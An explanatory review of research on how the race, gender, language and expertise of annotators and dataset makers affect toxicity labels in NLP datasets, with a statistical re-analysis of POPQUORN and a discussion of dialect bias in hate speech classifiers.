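# Does the Identity of Annotators and Practitioners Affect the Quality and Fairness of NLP Datasets?

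## How text datasets are labelled and where identity could matter

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that builds systems that handle human language, such as translators, chatbots and filters that remove abuse from comment sections. Many of these systems depend on labelled datasets, which are collections of texts that people have labelled with judgements such as "toxic" or "not toxic". A developer trains a model to reproduce these judgements on one part of the dataset and tests it on another. The people who assign the labels are called annotators, or raters in some papers. Practitioners are the people who design, collect, filter or document a dataset, or who build a model from it. An item is a single text or model response that needs a label.

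Researchers disagree about how much the race, gender, language background and expertise of annotators and practitioners affect the quality and fairness of datasets. Much of the debate is about toxicity (offensive, abusive or hateful text), because readers often disagree about what is toxic and because a wrong label can lead a platform to delete a harmless post or leave up an abusive one.

### One comment, from collection to model

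*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 6,822 posts that includes the sentence "All asians love kung fu movies." The sentence states a stereotype without an insult, and a reader could reasonably call it harmless or demeaning.

Dataset makers first have to choose the texts. Suvarna and colleagues drew 2,520 posts from ToxiGen, an older collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and balanced them across eight groups. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a preceding comment and a reply for each post, in a harmful and a benign version, and kept 4,302 of the results. Most makers of hate speech datasets start from real posts, which they usually find by keyword search. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, found that 73 of 135 datasets were built this way. A keyword search depends on what the searcher knows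 to look for. Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, describe a collection of about 19,000 tweets whose makers took their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups and added others by intuition. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to a single Australian television show.

Suvarna and colleagues asked annotators how toxic a post would be to the group it targets, from 1 (benign) to 5 (extremely toxic). An Asian annotator could consult their own reaction to the kung fu sentence, while other annotators had to guess how Asian people would react. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own view, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a fixed rule. Descriptive labels suit a study of what people believe,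 and prescriptive labels suit a company that has to enforce one content policy. When annotators apply a rule, the background of the practitioner who wrote it may matter more than their own, but no rule covers every case, and annotators use their own judgement for the rest.

Suvarna and colleagues recruited 828 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required them to be fluent in English and live in the United States. Many projects also screen their candidates. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), a contractor tested applicants on 50 questions and kept only those who got at least 75% right. Such a test can exclude people for their viewpoint as well as for carelessness, so Goyal and colleagues left out ambiguous examples about the groups under study to avoid declaring one answer correct.

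Each post in *ModelCitizens* received six ratings, three from in-group annotators, who belonged to the group the post targets, and three from outsiders. Suppose the Asian annotators rate the kung fu sentence 4, 4 and 4 and the others rate it 1, 2 and 2 (these ratings are invented). Suvarna and colleagues count any score above 3 as toxic, so the sentence is toxic by the in-group average of 4 but not by the average of all six ratings, 2.8, and a majority vote ends in a tie. Combining several labels into one by a rule like these is called aggregation. Wang and colleagues found that, of the 135 hate speech datasets, 48 used a simple majority, 27 brought in additional annotators, and nine discarded the items on which annotators disagreed.

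Suvarna and colleagues treated the in-group score as correct, set aside 669 posts for testing and trained their models on the rest. At that point the kung fu sentence has only one label, so a model trained on that label cannot learn that the annotators disagreed.

The identity of practitioners and annotators could have affected almost every step: the search terms, the wording of the question, the entry test, the make-up of the pool, and the rule for settling disputes. The identities of the text's author and of the people it is about are separate matters. The kung fu sentence, for example, has a target group and six annotators but no human author. The distinction matters for one of the best-known findings in the field, which Goyal and colleagues cite as motivation. Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity, tends to give higher scores to comments in African American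 English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. This finding concerns the comments' authors. It may stem from who labelled the training data, but the scores alone are not enough to establish that.

### Three claims that need different evidence

People who say that annotator identity matters may mean any of three things.

The claim that identity matters may mean that the average labels of two demographic groups differ systematically on the same items. Testing this requires each annotator's own labels, a record of who the annotator is, and a way to separate group differences from ordinary disagreement. In-group and out-group labels in *ModelCitizens* conflict on 27.5% of posts, but any two sets of three people would conflict on some. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, attributes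 disagreement to ambiguous texts and badly framed tasks as well as to annotators. It also cites a finding that annotators contradict themselves about a quarter of the time.

People who say annotator identity matters may mean that a difference between groups' labels affects the trained model. It does not necessarily do so, since aggregating the labels can cancel the difference or enlarge it. The direct test is to train the same kind of model on each group's labels and compare the outputs. Goyal and colleagues did this with three pools of American annotators who all labelled the same comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one was made up of people who were neither.

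Or they may mean that changing who does the work makes the dataset or the model better or fairer. This claim has practical consequences, and it can fail even when the other two hold, because a change in the model may not be an improvement. Supporting it requires showing a gain on a stated measure. Suvarna and colleagues report that one of their models, trained on in-group labels, beat OpenAI's o4-mini by 5.5% on their test posts. Part of that gain could come from the in-group labels and part from training on the same kind of posts as those in the test, and the figure does not separate the two.

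### Quality and fairness

"Quality" has at least three meanings in this literature. The most common is agreement between annotators, which researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic such as kappa. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Agreement depends heavily on instructions. Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Kappa was 0.20 in the group asked for a personal view, 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Nothing suggests that the people given detailed guidelines were better annotators.

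Quality can also mean accuracy, the share of labels that match an answer key, which is only as reliable as the key itself. When Suvarna and colleagues took in-group labels as correct, existing moderation systems averaged 63.6% accuracy, but the same systems could have scored differently against outsiders' labels. Finally, validity is how well labels measure what the dataset's makers set out to measure. Annotators who all apply the same poor definition of hate speech will agree with one another, but their labels will measure the wrong thing.

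Fairness here commonly refers to either errors or representation. A system is unfair in the first sense if it makes more mistakes on one group's posts than on another's, or more mistakes as judged by one group than by another. A dataset is unfair in the second sense if its final labels reflect some annotators' views much more closely than others'.

A dataset's measured quality can improve without its labels becoming fairer. In a hypothetical case, ten people label 100 comments about a minority, and two of the ten belong to it. The eight outsiders agree with each other on every comment, as do the two members, but the two groups disagree on 20. Agreement across all pairs of annotators is about 93%. If the practitioner drops the two members as unreliable, agreement rises to 100%, but no majority label changes. A model that learns those labels perfectly makes no errors by the outsiders' standard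 but is wrong on 20% of the comments by the members' standard.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that agreement statistics in general reward this kind of pruning. According to *NUTMEG* (2025), the statistical models commonly used to estimate annotators' reliability can also lead practitioners to mistake a systematic difference of view for bad work. The paper proposes an alternative model that estimates a separate correct label for each subpopulation. In simulations, the model's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, about equally well for minority and majority annotators. It did less well on items that few minority annotators had labelled, where a real difference of opinion is hard to tell from spam. Keeping every label would not solve the problem either, because some of the disagreement is spam.

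### What practitioners record about annotators

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed that practitioners remedy missing information by publishing a data statement, a short structured description, with each dataset. It describes the people who wrote the texts and, separately, the annotators and those who wrote their guidelines. Both parts include age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, and the part on annotators and guideline writers also includes relevant training. Their worked example is the tweet collection with the feminist search terms. Its annotators were 1,065 crowdworkers, for whom Bender and Friedman could report only country of residence, and 16 experts in feminism and anti-racism. Of the experts, 13 were women, 11 gave their ethnicity as white European, and 12 were native speakers of Danish, although the tweets were in English.

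In 2022 the field's main professional body, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), began to ask authors for some of this. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced a form that authors complete when they submit a paper. In the current version, ACL Rolling Review, the association's peer-review service, asks whether the paper reports the basic demographic and geographic characteristics of the annotators. The guidance under that question refers instead to the "author population", so a researcher who followed it literally might describe who wrote the texts and leave out who labelled them. Authors may also answer "no" if they justify it. The completed forms have been public since the EMNLP 2025 conference, under a rule set out in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

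*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured what NLP papers report about their annotators. The study used Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro to extract information on 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at ACL venues between 2018 and 2025. On a hand-coded sample of 41 papers, the model matched the agreed codes about as well as human coders matched one another. Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks and the annotators' expertise for 86.5%, but language proficiency for only 24.0% and training for 18.7%. They reported most demographic details even less often.

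| Reported about annotators | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The education row overstates how often papers report annotators' education, because the extraction rules counted it as reported whenever a paper described its annotators as experts. Race and ethnicity are missing from the table because Kunilovskaya and colleagues had no category for them. However, for many of the tasks, such as rating the fluency of a translation, few readers would want to know an annotator's politics.

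The rates rose after 2022, but the checklist may not have caused the rise. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of applicable details that its authors reported, then fitted a regression that allowed for both a jump and a change of slope in 2022. Scores had been rising since 2018. They rose modestly in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before, and the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

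Annotators' backgrounds plausibly matter when labelling hate speech, and demographic records for hate speech datasets are more complete, though they still have gaps. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of their 135 datasets (58%) included no annotator demographics. Age and gender were available for 33 datasets each, sexual orientation for six and political leanings for three.

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, sort datasets by how much their makers disclose about the annotations. Most makers release only the combined label, so nobody can check whether annotators disagreed. Some release the share of annotators who chose each label, which shows disagreement but not who disagreed. Others release each annotator's own labels, which lets researchers find clusters of like-minded annotators, but they can't tell whether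 a cluster corresponds to a gender or an ethnic group without demographic data. Prabhakaran and colleagues had both individual labels and demographics for a sentiment dataset with 1,481 annotators. They found that White annotators matched the majority label slightly better than Black annotators did, with average kappas of 0.42 and 0.37. They had to leave out every group with fewer than 50 members, including Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators (four people) and non-binary annotators (one person).

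Some datasets will continue to omit annotator demographics for good reason, since a list of ages and ethnicities can identify people in a small pool. Bender and Friedman suggest publishing ranges and asking annotators for permission. When demographics are missing, no one outside the project can tell whether the pool was uniform. If two toxicity datasets give conflicting results, a researcher usually cannot check whether different annotators are the reason, or whether a quality filter removed one group more than another. The evidence on identity therefore comes from a minority of datasets, whose makers probably recorded demographics because they expected them to matter, so it is much harder to say how large the effects are in ordinary NLP annotation.

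## Telling group differences from differences between individuals

An annotator who rates comments as more offensive than other people do may hold a view common in their ethnic group, or may just be strict. To tell which, researchers need ratings from many people in each group and a statistical model that keeps track of who gave each rating. Many studies have lacked one or the other, so some published group differences may be due to the particular individuals who took part.

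The clearest case is POPQUORN, a dataset that two research teams have analysed with different results.

### The POPQUORN study

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) divided 1,484 people in the United States among four tasks and collected 45,000 annotations. Prolific supplied samples that matched the US population by sex, age and race.

| Task | What annotators did | Annotations | Annotators | Items |
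|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Rated Reddit comments from 1 to 5 | 13,036 | 262 | 1,500 |
| Politeness | Rated work emails from 1 to 5 | 25,042 | 506 | 3,718 |
| Question answering | Highlighted the answer in a passage | 4,576 | 459 | 1,000 |
| Rewriting | Made a work email more polite | 2,346 | 257 | 1,429 |

In the offensiveness task, each person rated 50 comments and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Pei and Jurgens chose more borderline comments because they expected raters' backgrounds to matter most for them, so group differences may be larger in this data than among comments in general.

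They report regressions on annotators' demographics for every task except rewriting. Compared with Asian annotators, the reference group, Black annotators rated comments 0.18 points more offensive and Hispanic annotators rated them 0.41 points less offensive. Non-binary annotators gave lower offensiveness ratings than men, and people in their early sixties gave higher ratings than those under 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. In the politeness task, Black annotators found emails more polite than Asian annotators did, and people with degrees found them less polite than people without. Scores in question answering also varied with race, age and education, even though the questions have right answers.

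Pei and Jurgens concluded that "who annotates your data matters" and recommended demographically balanced annotator pools. They warned that a classifier trained on White annotators' labels may underestimate how offensive a comment is to Black and Asian people.

### Two regressions on the same ratings

A regression estimates how the average rating changes with each characteristic of the annotators while the others stay fixed. Pei and Jurgens used a multilevel model, a regression that allows for repeated ratings. In symbols, the rating that annotator j gives to item i is

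yᵢⱼ = α + βxⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here α is the overall starting level, xⱼ stands for the annotator's gender, age, race and education, β for the effects of those characteristics, and eᵢⱼ for the remaining variation. The random intercept uᵢ gives each comment its own baseline. Without it, an annotator who happened to receive the worst comments would look strict.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reproduced this regression on the offensiveness ratings and then added a random intercept for annotators:

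yᵢⱼ = α + βxⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼ

The new term, vⱼ, represents how strict or lenient the annotator is compared with others of the same gender, age, race and education. With item intercepts only, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant at the 5% level, but none was once annotator intercepts were added. The table gives five of the 16 coefficients, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | Compared with | Item intercepts only | p | Item and annotator intercepts | p |
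|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Asian | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.00004 | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic | Asian | −0.406 (0.078) | 0.0000002 | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
| White | Asian | −0.105 (0.038) | 0.005 | −0.099 (0.135) | 0.46 |
| Non-binary | Men | −0.235 (0.060) | 0.0001 | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |
| Aged 25–29 | Over 65 | −0.300 (0.045) | below 0.0001 | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.06 |

The estimated differences hardly changed. Black annotators still rated comments almost 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators. But the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, grew from 0.045 to 0.160. If the two groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 24% of samples, compared with 0.004% under the item-only regression.

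The annotator intercepts do not absorb the effect of race, even though each annotator's race is the same in all 50 ratings. Random intercepts are assumed to centre on zero whatever the annotator's demographics, so a difference that a whole group shares stays in β. If the model instead allowed each annotator any baseline at all, race would have nothing left to explain. The nearly unchanged coefficients support this.

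### Why 13,000 ratings are worth about 1,000

The 13,036 ratings came from only 262 people. When a strict annotator gives 50 high ratings, the item-only regression treats them as 50 independent pieces of evidence about that person's group, even though they mostly show that one person is strict.

The cost of ignoring this is easy to work out. Suppose a group has J annotators who each rate m comments. Set aside the differences between comments, and let σᵥ² be the variance of the annotators' baselines and σₑ² the variance of what remains. The variance of the group's average rating is

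σᵥ²/J + σₑ²/(Jm)

More ratings per person shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only with more people. Now let ρ, the intraclass correlation, be the share of the variance that comes from annotators' baselines, σᵥ²/(σᵥ² + σₑ²). The expression above then equals the variance for Jm independent ratings multiplied by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If annotators had identical baselines, ρ would be 0 and every rating would count as a separate observation. If each annotator's ratings differed from the comments' baselines by a constant amount, ρ would be 1 and an annotator's 50 ratings would give no more information than one.

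The published standard errors imply a ρ of about 0.24 for POPQUORN. When Maurer and colleagues added annotator intercepts, the squared standard error for Black annotators grew by a factor of about 12.8, and ρ comes from solving 1 + 49ρ = 12.8. So for comparing groups of annotators, the 13,036 ratings carry about as much information as 1,020 independent ones.

If ρ stays the same, having the 262 annotators rate 100 comments each would double the cost but lower the standard error only from 0.160 to about 0.157. Spreading the original 13,000 ratings over 1,300 people, with ten comments each, would halve the standard error to about 0.08.

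A small intraclass correlation does not justify leaving out the annotator intercepts. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) gives 0.3 as the level above which random intercepts are necessary, counting clustering by items and annotators together. But the design effect also depends on m, the number of ratings per person. With 50 ratings per person, a ρ of only 0.05 would more than triple the variance.

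POPQUORN was not unusual in this respect. Maurer and colleagues list two 2021 regression studies of toxic comments that used neither kind of intercept. But *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a study of toxicity ratings that Pei and Jurgens cite, included an intercept for each annotator.

Group differences sometimes remain significant under the stricter model. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each labelled sexist or not by six people. In a regression without random intercepts, all nine demographic coefficients were significant. With random intercepts for tweets and annotators, gender and age were no longer significant. However, Latino annotators were still less likely to call a tweet sexist than White annotators, as were people with only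 a high school education compared with those with a bachelor's degree, and people living in Africa compared with those living in Europe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, also used both kinds of intercept to model 252 people's ratings of 1,340 chatbot conversations. Neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but age did, and so did some combinations of race and gender.

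### What the re-analysis leaves open

Black and Asian annotators may rate comments differently even though the p-value for the difference is 0.24. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.50 on the five-point scale. According to *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023), POPQUORN's offensiveness scores have a standard deviation of 0.76, so a difference of 0.50 would be about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is not negligible. If the true difference were 0.187, a study with this standard error would detect it only about one time in five.

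Showing that a difference is too small to matter requires a separate test, in which the researcher says what size would matter and shows that the whole interval falls below it. If that size were 0.1 points, a study like POPQUORN would need about ten times as many annotators, even if the estimate were exactly zero. Homan and colleagues did something similar by treating effects of up to 0.05 in their model's units as negligible. They estimated an 89% probability that a difference between men and women exists, an 83% probability that it is more than negligible, and a 38% probability that it is large, which is more information than "not significant" would have given.

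The choice of reference group also matters. Both regressions compare each race with Asian annotators, who were few, so uncertainty about that small group affects every comparison. The gap between Black and White annotators is wider, at 0.187 + 0.099 = 0.286 points, and bears most directly on Pei and Jurgens's warning about White annotators. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives this gap a standard error of about 0.10, which would make it significant even with annotator intercepts, but only a new fit to the raw ratings could confirm that.

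Maurer and colleagues did use White annotators as the reference group in their main analysis, where no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. That model had 455 candidate effects, including many linguistic features, and a built-in assumption that pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero. It suits a search for the strongest predictors better than a test of one particular difference. Two interactions did survive. Hateful words raised offensiveness ratings more among older annotators than among younger ones, and men and women differed in how they responded to comments that named people. So groups with similar average ratings can still react differently to particular kinds of text. (The patterns varied across the three other datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed.)

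The re-analysis of the offensiveness ratings doesn't settle the results for the other tasks. The politeness annotators also rated about 50 emails each. If their baselines varied as much as those of the offensiveness annotators, the politeness coefficient for Black annotators (0.192) would have a standard error of about 0.11 and would no longer be significant, while the coefficient for a college degree (−0.145) would have a standard error of about 0.05 and would still be significant. These standard errors depend on an assumed value of ρ, but it seems likely that some of POPQUORN's findings would hold up and others would not.

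### Multiple tests, small groups and different comments

Each POPQUORN regression tests 16 coefficients. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result. The Holm correction, a common remedy, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024), which used annotator intercepts, an apparent effect of gender on sexism labels was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests.

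Correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a standard error that is too small. All 14 significant coefficients in the item-only regression would pass the Holm correction, but none stays significant once the model includes annotator intercepts.

Researchers also make multiple comparisons when they pick out a striking example. Homan and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 White raters. A simple test of this gap gives a p-value of about 0.02. However, the same raters judged 350 conversations, and about 17 would show a gap significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The history of lynching makes a real difference plausible, but one selected conversation is weak evidence for it.

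Small groups are a problem in most of these datasets. The standard errors suggest that POPQUORN's offensiveness task had roughly 20 Asian annotators and perhaps half a dozen Hispanic ones. Two or three unusually lenient people could account for the large Hispanic coefficient. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a later study that reused the POPQUORN ratings, removed Hispanic and non-binary annotators because there were too few to give stable results. Mohammadi and colleagues dropped every category with less than 2% of their annotators, which removed 69 of 725 people. Removing small groups avoids false findings, but the results then don't cover the people left out.

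A small group can also look different just because its averages are noisier. Pei and Jurgens compared each race's average ratings in POPQUORN with the comments' original scores from an older dataset, Ruddit. The correlation was 0.66 for White annotators and about 0.4 for Black and Asian annotators, and they inferred that Ruddit mostly reflects White annotators' views. But in a sample that matches the US population, a typical comment might have six ratings from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. POPQUORN's annotators had an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect. At that level of agreement, averaging six ratings instead of one would raise a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.64. So most of the gap could arise even if the two groups held identical views.

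Annotators may also have seen different items. In POPQUORN each person rated 50 of 1,500 comments, so two annotators had fewer than two comments in common on average. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) raises the possibility that difficult texts are unevenly distributed across groups, and that a few prolific annotators dominate their group's results. Item intercepts account for differences in how offensive the comments are, provided that people from several groups rated each comment. *Annotators with Attitudes* used annotator intercepts but no item intercepts in its analysis of a larger set of posts, so differences between posts could be mistaken for differences between groups. The cleanest solution is to have everyone rate the same items, as 104 raters did for Homan and colleagues' 350 conversations.

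### Measuring polarization instead of averages

All of these regressions compare averages, but two groups can have the same average even when their ratings are spread differently. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a POPQUORN comment that criticises male politicians for telling women what to do with their bodies. Four men rated its offensiveness 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women rated it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women disagreed with each other much more than the men did.

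Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use an existing measure of polarization based on the shape of a bar chart showing how many annotators chose each rating. The score is the largest rise from one bar to the next, moving outwards from the tallest bar in either direction, divided by the height of the tallest bar. It is 0 when the bars only fall away from the peak, and 1 when there are two equally tall peaks with an empty bar between them. In the example above, the men score 0, the women 0.5, and all eight people together 0.33.

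If men and women disagree about a comment, the ratings of all annotators together will have two peaks, while the ratings within each gender will have only one. A drop in polarization after splitting the annotators by gender therefore suggests that gender explains some of the disagreement. A random split can also produce a drop, so Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos compare each real group with random groups of the same size. They compare the groups on each comment and then average the results. If they pooled the ratings first, a comment that only men found toxic could cancel out one that only women found toxic.

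Their score for a group, which they call apunim, is

(P_group − P_random) / (1 − P_random)

where P_group is the average polarization within the group and P_random is the average within random groups. A score near 0 means that the group is no more or less divided than a random one. The paper interprets a positive score as a sign that the group disagrees with other annotators and a negative score as a sign that its members disagree among themselves. The formula implies something else, since greater division within a group raises P_group and therefore the score. For this reason it is safer to read a significant score as evidence that a group differs from random groups than to rely on its sign.

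Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos also asked whether some grouping of the annotators could always account for the polarization. For each comment, they looked for a set of three or more annotators whose ratings had a single peak. In two datasets with five or six annotators per comment, some comments had no such set, so no grouping of the available annotators could explain all the disagreement. In DICES, a public release of the chatbot ratings that Homan and colleagues analysed, every conversation had such a set. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suggest that small panels may be missing members of some unrecorded group.

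Another, simpler explanation is that the result may reflect the size of the panels more than what divides people. DICES raters chose among three answers, so any five of them must include three whose choices form a single peak. On a five-point scale, any 11 annotators must include three who gave the same rating.

To find out how many annotators a study needs, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew samples of different sizes and measured how much the polarization estimates varied. The estimates became steadier as samples grew, with little improvement beyond about 20 annotators per item. Only DICES had enough annotators to test this. Twenty may be too few for minority groups, because the measure needs at least three people from a group, and 20 annotators from a pool that is 13% Black would include two or three Black people on average. The design effect would also still apply if the 20 ratings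 per item came from the same small set of people throughout the dataset.

After a Holm correction, race had significant scores in three of the four datasets and gender in two.

| Dataset | Ratings per item | Significant scores for race | Significant scores for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media comments (Kumar and colleagues, 2021) | About 5 | Black 0.207 | None |
| Posts from *Annotators with Attitudes* | 5–6 | None | Men 0.091, women −0.244 |
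| DICES-350 | 123 | Black −0.043, Asian 0.066 | None |
| DICES-990 | About 73 | Black 0.091, Latino −0.133, White −0.120, other 0.075 | Men 0.028, women −0.025 |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos overstate their findings when they call race and gender consistent causes of polarization. Most of the scores are small, and the score for Black annotators is negative in one part of DICES and positive in the other. The largest score in the study, 0.532 for transgender annotators in the social media data, is based on only 31 ratings.

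The method also has the weakness that Maurer and colleagues found in the POPQUORN analysis, because its input for each comment lists ratings and group labels but not which person gave each rating. The DICES-350 result for Black annotators draws on 9,077 ratings, but the published counts imply that only 29 people gave them. A few unusual raters could affect hundreds of conversations, and drawing new random groups for each conversation would not reveal this. The scores are a reason to look beyond averages, but they do not overturn the POPQUORN re-analysis.

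### A checklist for reading a study of group differences

- **People:** How many annotators are in each group? The number of ratings can be very misleading.
- **Intercepts:** Does the model include one for annotators and one for items? If the annotator intercept is missing and each person gave about 50 ratings, the true standard errors could easily be two to four times as large.
- **Reference group:** Which group are the others compared with, and is it large enough to give a stable baseline?
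- **Interval:** Does the confidence interval include zero? Does it also include differences large enough to matter?
- **Number of tests:** How many groups, tasks and outcomes did the researchers compare, and did they correct for this?
- **Items:** Did the groups rate the same texts, and did the researchers select texts that were likely to divide people?
- **Exclusions:** Which groups did the researchers drop or merge because they were small?

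## Race, dialect and judgements of offensive language

Much of the concern about annotators' race grew out of a finding about the dialect of tweets. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that annotators of two widely used datasets had labelled tweets in African American English (AAE) as toxic more often than other tweets, and that models trained on those labels did the same. The evidence on whether Black annotators would have labelled the tweets differently is weaker.

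### Toxicity labels on tweets in AAE

One dataset has 24,783 tweets, which crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other has 99,996 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none. Neither includes the race of the people who wrote the tweets, so Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using an existing model built from US census figures on race and 60 million tweets with known locations.

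The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42 in the smaller dataset and with "abusive" at 0.355 in the larger one. Correlations with the most serious labels were much weaker, at −0.06 for "hate speech" and 0.14 for "hateful". Most of the correlation with "hateful" came from tweets containing one reclaimed slur. When the researchers removed those tweets, it fell to 0.05, while the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly.

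These correlations don't show that annotators misjudged anything. The smaller dataset contains tweets found by searching for terms from an online list of hate speech vocabulary, so its AAE tweets may really have been more offensive than AAE tweets in general. A model trained on the dataset can still learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of offence.

To see whether this happened, Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and checked its errors on held-out tweets. They then ran both classifiers on two large collections that were not selected for offensive words: 56 million tweets with estimated dialects, and 5.4 million tweets from people who had reported their race in a survey.

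| | Smaller dataset ("offensive"): AAE or Black authors | Smaller dataset: White-aligned English or White authors | Larger dataset ("abusive"): AAE or Black authors | Larger dataset: White-aligned English or White authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tweets without the label that the classifier gave it to | 46.3% | 9.0% | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Held-out tweets with some other label that the classifier marked "none" | 1.1% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 30.5% |
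| Average predicted probability of the label, by dialect | 38.7% | 18.5% | 24.6% | 11.4% |
| Average predicted probability of the label, by authors' reported race | 20.0% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

The classifiers wrongly flagged far more AAE tweets than White-aligned ones, and missed more of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had objected to. This disparity was not visible in overall accuracy, which on the smaller dataset was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for White-aligned English (87.5%). The AAE accuracy and the 46.3% false-positive rate together imply that annotators called at least 87% of the AAE test tweets offensive, so a classifier that nearly always guessed "offensive" would usually have been right.

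The comparison on unselected tweets avoids the keyword problem but assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. The gap between users of different races is smaller than the gap between dialects, probably because many African Americans tweet in AAE only sometimes or never.

Sap and colleagues also checked Perspective API in December 2018 and found that it penalised certain phrases severely. In their best-known example, it gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although AAE speakers understand both as harmless. But the penalty for the average tweet was slight. Across 100,000 random tweets, the correlation between AAE and Perspective's scores was only 0.06, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled datasets.

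According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same pattern in 2019 when they trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. All five classifiers predicted abuse more often in AAE tweets. Goyal and colleagues add that, in the same work, even a classifier trained on expert labels marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones.

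### Telling annotators about dialect

Sap and colleagues then tested whether more information would change the labels. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five new annotations of each under three conditions, with different workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk in each. The 110 workers in the control condition saw only the tweet. Another 143 saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the tweet and the likely race of its author. All the workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

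| "Yes" answers for AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With author's likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All of the differences from the control condition were significant except the effect of dialect on what workers themselves found offensive.

This experiment varied the information given to annotators, not their race, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that annotators' race matters. Between 72% and 77% of the workers in each condition were White. The results suggest that a mostly White workforce labels AAE less harshly when it has more context, but they do not show how Black workers would have labelled it. *Annotators with Attitudes* later compared annotators by race and found, contrary to the researchers' expectations, that their race did not affect their ratings of AAE posts.

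Besides giving information, the extra instructions told workers that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority" and named examples that AAE speakers consider harmless. Some workers may have changed their minds about the tweets, while others may have followed what looked like a hint about the right answer. The treatment therefore made the task somewhat less descriptive and more prescriptive. The paper itself raises the possibility that workers wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

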